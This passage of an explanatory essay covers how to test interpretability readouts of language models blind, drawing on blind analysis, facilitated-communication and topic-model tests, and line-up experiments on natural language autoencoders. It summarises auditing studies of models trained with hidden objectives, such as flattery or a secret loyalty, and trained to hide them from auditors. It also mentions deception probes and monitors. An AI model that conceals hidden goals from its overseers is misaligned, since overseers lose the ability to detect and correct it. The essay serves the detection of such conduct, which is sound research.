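Their suggestions led Anthropic to run further tests. In one, Claude read a passage that hinted at France without naming it, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in early workspace layers made Claude about five times as likely to fail when it had to avoid France, but hardly affected its ability to name France. This suggests that Claude uses the direction for deliberate control, a function that the theory associates with consciousness.

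The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* rejects the comparison because the J-lens selects for reportable states. If a theory also treats reportable information as conscious, its prediction and the evidence for it come from the same source, so no result could count against it. The essay also cites an early outside analysis of open models that did not show the sharp division between layers that the paper found in Sonnet 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the method, accepts the resemblance to access consciousness but says that calling these states conscious would be "getting ahead of ourselves".

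The essay's objection weakens conclusions about consciousness more than it weakens the J-lens as a tool. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" could have failed, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that the swap will change the number of legs in an answer. The dispute changes little for an auditor who finds "panic" in a readout, because even a conscious system could be representing a kernel panic.

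## How can readouts be tested blind?

An auditor who sees the readout "panic" next to a transcript in which a model fabricates a result already knows which interpretation would fit. In a *blinded test*, the analyst doesn't know which readout belongs to which condition or which answer the experimenter expects, so her expectations can't bias her toward that answer. Other fields have used blinding for decades, but they differ in what they hide and from whom.

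### Blind analysis in physics

In a blind analysis, scientists work with altered data and learn their actual results only once the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015). They can still find errors in their programs and decide which measurements to exclude, but they can't tell which decision would help their theory. Inside Higher Ed reports that the method is common in several subfields of physics. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, have urged other sciences to adopt it.

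Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that one person can't do this alone. A data manager has to alter or mask the data before handing them to the analyst, who then decides how to analyze them. For readouts, the data manager could collect 100 from tests and 100 from real use, mix them and remove their labels. The analyst could then choose a layer and a list of suspicious words without knowing how either choice would affect the difference between the two groups. This guards against forking paths, but only if the analyst can't infer the labels from the readouts themselves. For example, a readout that mentions a multiple-choice question almost certainly comes from a test.

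### Two pictures and one keyboard

Facilitated communication is a discredited technique for people who cannot speak. A helper, called the facilitator, supports the person's hand or arm while they type. The messages could be coherent, but nobody could tell from reading them which of the two wrote them.

*Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, describes a 1993 test in which Wheeler and colleagues used a T-shaped screen to show the facilitator and the person being helped a picture each, hidden from the other. The pair typed the correct name only when both saw the same picture. When the pictures differed, any label that matched a picture matched the facilitator's. Facilitators appear to be unaware that they write the messages, and the evidence surprises them.

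A verbalizer is like the facilitator because it produces every word of the readout and usually shares much of the target's knowledge. Tests that give the target and the verbalizer different knowledge, such as PersonaQA, use the same logic as the two-picture test. With readouts, however, the results sometimes indicate that the information came from the target, as with the secret words that Torrielli and colleagues recovered.

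The trials with matching pictures were essential because they showed that the pair could type correct answers with the screen in place, so the screen didn't explain the failures. A verbalizer can also fail for an uninteresting reason, such as being unable to read an unfamiliar model's activations, so a fair test should include some facts that the verbalizer can report for that model.

### Finding the intruder

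Topic models raised a problem similar to the one with lens readouts. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes and represents each theme by its most probable words. Researchers usually looked at these lists and judged that they made sense. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) replaced this impression with a task that people could fail. They took a topic's five most probable words, added one improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to find the intruder. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they have to guess, and one in six will be right by chance.

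One topic from *New York Times* articles consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight people picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although it was one of the topic's own words.

In another task, people saw an article's title and first few sentences alongside four topics, and had to pick out the one to which the model assigned a low probability for that article. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The kind that usually predicted new text best did worst on both tasks. A good prediction score was therefore no evidence that people could make sense of the topics, much as a high FVE is no evidence that an NLA's sentences are true.

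For a lens, the equivalent of the word task would mix the top five words from one activation with a word from another. That would test only whether the words belong together, and even random directions in BERT produced lists with a clear pattern. A more informative test would show people a conversation with four readouts and ask which one came from it. But they could choose correctly just because the conversation and one readout are both about cooking, even if everything else in that readout is false.

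### True accounts among close rivals

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* separates finding the right conversation from rejecting false claims about it. Denamganaï built line-ups in four steps:

1. An NLA describes one activation from near the end of a real conversation between a user and a chatbot.
2. A language model reads the conversation and writes a short, true account of one aspect, such as its topic or what the user asks for.
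3. The same model edits this account into up to eight rivals, changing one or two claims in each. For example, "a reality-shifting adventure" becomes "a time-traveling adventure".
4. A different language model, the judge, reads only the NLA's text and picks the account that it supports.

In an easier version, the judge had to pick the true account from a set that also included accounts of other conversations. The experiment covered 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B.

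A rival account entered a line-up only if none of its new words appeared in the conversation and a model that had read the conversation picked the true account over it in both orders of presentation. Checking both orders was necessary because, when that model compared two true accounts, it picked the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. But the judge may spot an edited sentence because it sounds slightly odd, so Denamganaï also gave the judge an NLA text from another conversation and used that score as the baseline. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.563 with the wrong text and 0.615 with the right one, which closes 12% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. If every line-up had contained eight rivals, the judge would have picked the true account about 22% of the time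 with the wrong text and 32% with the right one, but many had fewer, so these percentages are rough.

The table gives the judge's gains for each kind of text:

| What the judge read | Finding the right conversation | Finding the true account among close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | 99.7% |
| Gemma's NLA | 77% | 26% |
| Qwen's NLA | 73% | 12% |
| Gemma's activation oracle, at the NLA's layer | 60% | 19% |
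| Gemma's activation oracle, at its usual layer | 47% | 8% |
| Gemma's logit lens | 21% | 7% |
| Qwen's logit lens | 6% | 2% |

Denamganaï then reworded the true accounts so that they no longer shared phrasing with the rival accounts. The NLAs' gains barely changed, at about 12% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma, and the transcript still gave 92%.

Most other ways of scoring the accounts also did much better at finding the conversation than at telling close rivals apart. For Qwen, all but one of the methods that used the activation or the NLA's text gained 58% to 74% on the first task but at most 18% on the second. The exception, a small model that checks whether one text implies another, had no reliable gain on either. The methods based on an NLA's reconstructor had no reliable gain left after the rewording, so their scores had probably depended more on phrasing than on facts.

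The transcript's score was near-perfect partly because a model reading the transcript had already approved every line-up. Even without that screening, no readout could have scored higher than the transcript, because every fact in question can be determined from the conversation.

The experiment also does not show where the details were lost. Many of them may have been missing from the activations or hard to read from them, since a linear probe on the same activations gained only 17% against close rivals. In the first conversations that Denamganaï inspected, Gemma's NLA mostly described the format and plan of the coming reply, which the line-ups rarely tested. The activation oracle received only the request "Describe this text." It might have done better with questions about the accounts, since it was trained to answer questions.

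Even with these limits, the results suggest that a readout that clearly fits the conversation may still give auditors little help in deciding whether a particular claim is true. A second decoder may not help much either. In the same study, 71% of the concepts in the oracle's answers had no support in the NLA's text for the same activation, and 84% of the NLA's concepts had no support in the oracle's answers.

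### Did a hint cause the answer?

Readouts would be more valuable if they revealed something that can't be determined from the transcript. Denamganaï tested one such fact with multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a single letter. Each question followed a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)." Other hints were answer metadata, a supposedly hidden grading function, or information from unauthorized access.

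The judge had to choose between "the hint drove the answer" and "the answer is the model's own". If the model answers B without a hint and D with a hint naming D, the hint caused the answer. In the control cases, the same hint named the answer that the model gave anyway. Both transcripts contain a hint naming a letter, followed by that letter, so only the run without a hint distinguishes them, and the judge never saw that run.

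Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, whereas control hints often pointed to the right one. Someone who knew the correct answers could therefore score 0.82 on one set of questions, without learning anything about the model, by saying that the hint had changed the answer whenever the hint was wrong. To account for this shortcut, Denamganaï also calculated a score using only the cases with wrong hints, weighted so that the shortcut would score 0.5.

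Methods that read the NLA's text gained at most about 8% on any version of the task, and the logit lens and the activation oracle gained at most 5%. None of the NLA texts taken just before the answer mentioned a hint. Yet linear probes trained on the same activations distinguished the two cases with an AUC of about 0.72 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. So the activations contained at least some of the information, but the decoders did not put it into words.

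These results come from one position per question. Denamganaï tested nine positions on Qwen and chose the one where the probe worked best, which makes Qwen's probe look slightly better than it is. At the last token of the hint, Qwen's NLA described the hint whether or not the hint changed the answer. An auditor who found "a professor's opinion" in that readout could easily conclude that the model had followed the professor, which would be wrong in the control cases.

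### Searching for an objective nobody has named

An audit is harder than a line-up because the auditor has no list of options that includes the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, interpretability helped, but searching the training data by meaning was a strong baseline.

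This blinding is stricter than in many case studies, where the people interpreting a readout already had a good idea of the answer. But the teams could combine several methods, so their success doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. The game also predates activation oracles and NLAs.

A game with one model has only one answer to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 56 models and replaced the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. The agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Allowing ten guesses raises the success rates, but the agent had ten with every tool, so the comparison between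 tools is fair.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts and none of the tested model's internals, raised success to between 52% and 58%. Five other tools, including activation oracles and the logit lens, did use the model's internals. They raised success from 40% to 47% on average for models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and tools that helped on easy models often lowered success on harder ones. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, while the logit lens helped little in any setting.

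Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed good evidence when tested separately but did not help the auditing agent. The agent sometimes used them too little, had trouble separating useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Testing a decoder alone can therefore overestimate its value in an audit.

### A protocol with forty trials

These designs can be combined to test what a model believes. To extend the example of the fictional company, a researcher could train one version of a model on documents saying that the company contacts AI systems only to test them, and three other versions on documents saying that it is bankrupt, belongs to a government, or sells stolen data. All four versions then read the same ordinary messages from the company. An analyst sees one readout at a time and has to say which version produced it. Because the messages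 are the same for all four versions, the analyst can't use them to tell the versions apart.

The researcher should first confirm from the models' behavior that they learned the different beliefs. The test could then proceed as follows:

1. *Write down the prediction.* For example, the analyst will identify the right version in at least 16 of 40 trials.
2. *Fix the choices.* Use practice messages to select the decoder, layer, token position, question and scoring rule, and don't change them afterward.
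3. *Collect separate trials.* Use 40 different messages and choose the version at random for each.
4. *Mix in decoys.* Add 20 readouts from the original model, which never read the documents, and have the analyst rate her confidence every time. If she is as confident about decoys as about real readouts, her confidence is no guide. The decoys don't count toward the 40.
5. *Hide the labels.* A colleague or a program removes file names, shuffles the order and keeps the key.
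6. *Reveal nothing until the end.* With feedback, the analyst could learn to recognize a version by some habit unrelated to its belief.
7. *Report every trial*, including readouts that made no sense.

With four options, an analyst who guesses will be right in 10 of 40 trials on average. The probability of at least 16 correct answers by guessing is

P(X ≥ 16) = sum over k from 16 to 40 of C(40, k) · 0.25^k · 0.75^(40−k) ≈ 0.026

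or about 3%. C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials are correct. For at least 15 correct answers, the probability is 5.4%, just above the usual threshold.

The calculation is valid only if the analyst follows the steps. If she tried five layers and reported the best, at least one would reach 16 correct answers by luck about 12% of the time, assuming independent results. Discarding trials is just as misleading. Guessing produces 13 or more correct answers out of 40 about 18% of the time. But if the analyst got 13 right and dropped eight of her mistakes as "unreadable", her score would become 13 out of 32, and the chance of doing at least that well by guessing would appear to be less than 4%.

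Sixteen correct answers would be evidence that the readouts carry information about how the versions differ. But the analyst would have been wrong in the other 24 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy would run from about 25% to 57%. Passing the test also wouldn't show whether the difference is a belief or only an association with the company's name.

Failing the test would be weak evidence against the decoder, because an analyst whose true accuracy is 40% would get at least 16 answers right only 56% of the time. With 100 trials, someone guessing would get at least 34 right about 3% of the time, while this analyst would do so about 91% of the time.

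### Is blinding worth the trouble?

A blinded test takes time, and the version described above requires four trained models. The computing can be inexpensive for small models. Denamganaï ran the line-up experiments on one AMD Radeon 8060S, a graphics processor for personal computers, and used an outside service for the judge. Torrielli and colleagues' secret-keeping models were ordinary models with small add-ons. Testing a frontier model would cost much more, and an auditor with a deadline can't test every lead blind, but often she doesn't need to. If a readout suggests a fault in the training data, searching the data is quicker and gives stronger evidence. Blinding is most useful for claims about beliefs and intentions, because there is no record of them to search.

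Another objection is that blinding removes context that a good auditor would use. An analyst who sees only "panic" can't know that the model was working on an operating system kernel. One solution is to give every analyst the transcript and hide only whether the readout is real or comes from a matched conversation. If real readouts don't lead to better answers than the decoys, they add nothing to the transcript. Parrack and colleagues made a similar comparison for deception probes, measuring how much a monitor improves when it can also see the probe's scores. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that they found only a weak improvement.

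An analyst could also explore readouts blind by browsing them with their labels removed and sorting them into groups before learning which came from tests. Where the content reveals the labels, she can explore one set of conversations freely and save another for the blinded test. mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) calls blind analysis an interesting idea but finds it unclear how it would work when an analyst forms a story after looking at the data. MacCoun and Perlmutter argue that blinding can help creativity by exposing investigators to unexpected patterns. Bayesian Spectacles presents it as an alternative to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan in advance.

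The most serious difficulty is that language models used as judges, which make large experiments practical, may share the verbalizer's biases. Denamganaï ran two relevant checks. The first added the made-up word "zorblax" to the true account and to the judge's evidence. The judge then scored 0.976, so it does use the evidence it is given. The second replaced the judge with the model that had written the accounts, which Qwen's verbalizer is also based on. With this judge, the gains from Qwen's NLA were 11%, and 8% after rewording, slightly below those with the original judge, so the model did not favor its own writing.

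Neither check rules out a bias shared by the judge and the model that writes the readouts. Both may have learned from similar texts that an AI in a strange situation suspects a test, so the judge may accept such a claim too easily. In a balanced test with four options, this bias can't raise the score by itself, because a judge that always gives the same answer is right only a quarter of the time. The bias is a much bigger problem when a judge counts mentions of suspicion in readouts with no known answer. Having people answer a random sample of the same trials would show whether they and the judge make the same mistakes.

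### Tests that remain proposals

Researchers have run line-ups with language models as judges, and both people and agents have audited models without knowing what was hidden in them. In Denamganaï's line-ups, a language model stood in for a human reader, so we don't know how well people would do. No published test of a belief or intention appears to combine a written prediction, decoys, hidden labels and a report of every trial.

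Denamganaï proposes several further experiments. One would add a direction to the model's activations without changing the transcript, so a reader of the text couldn't tell the two internal states apart. The researcher would have to check from the model's later replies that the change had the intended effect. Another would ask an activation oracle about each candidate account instead of asking for a general description. A third would train NLAs to distinguish true accounts from similar false ones, since their current training never rewards them for ruling out a false account.
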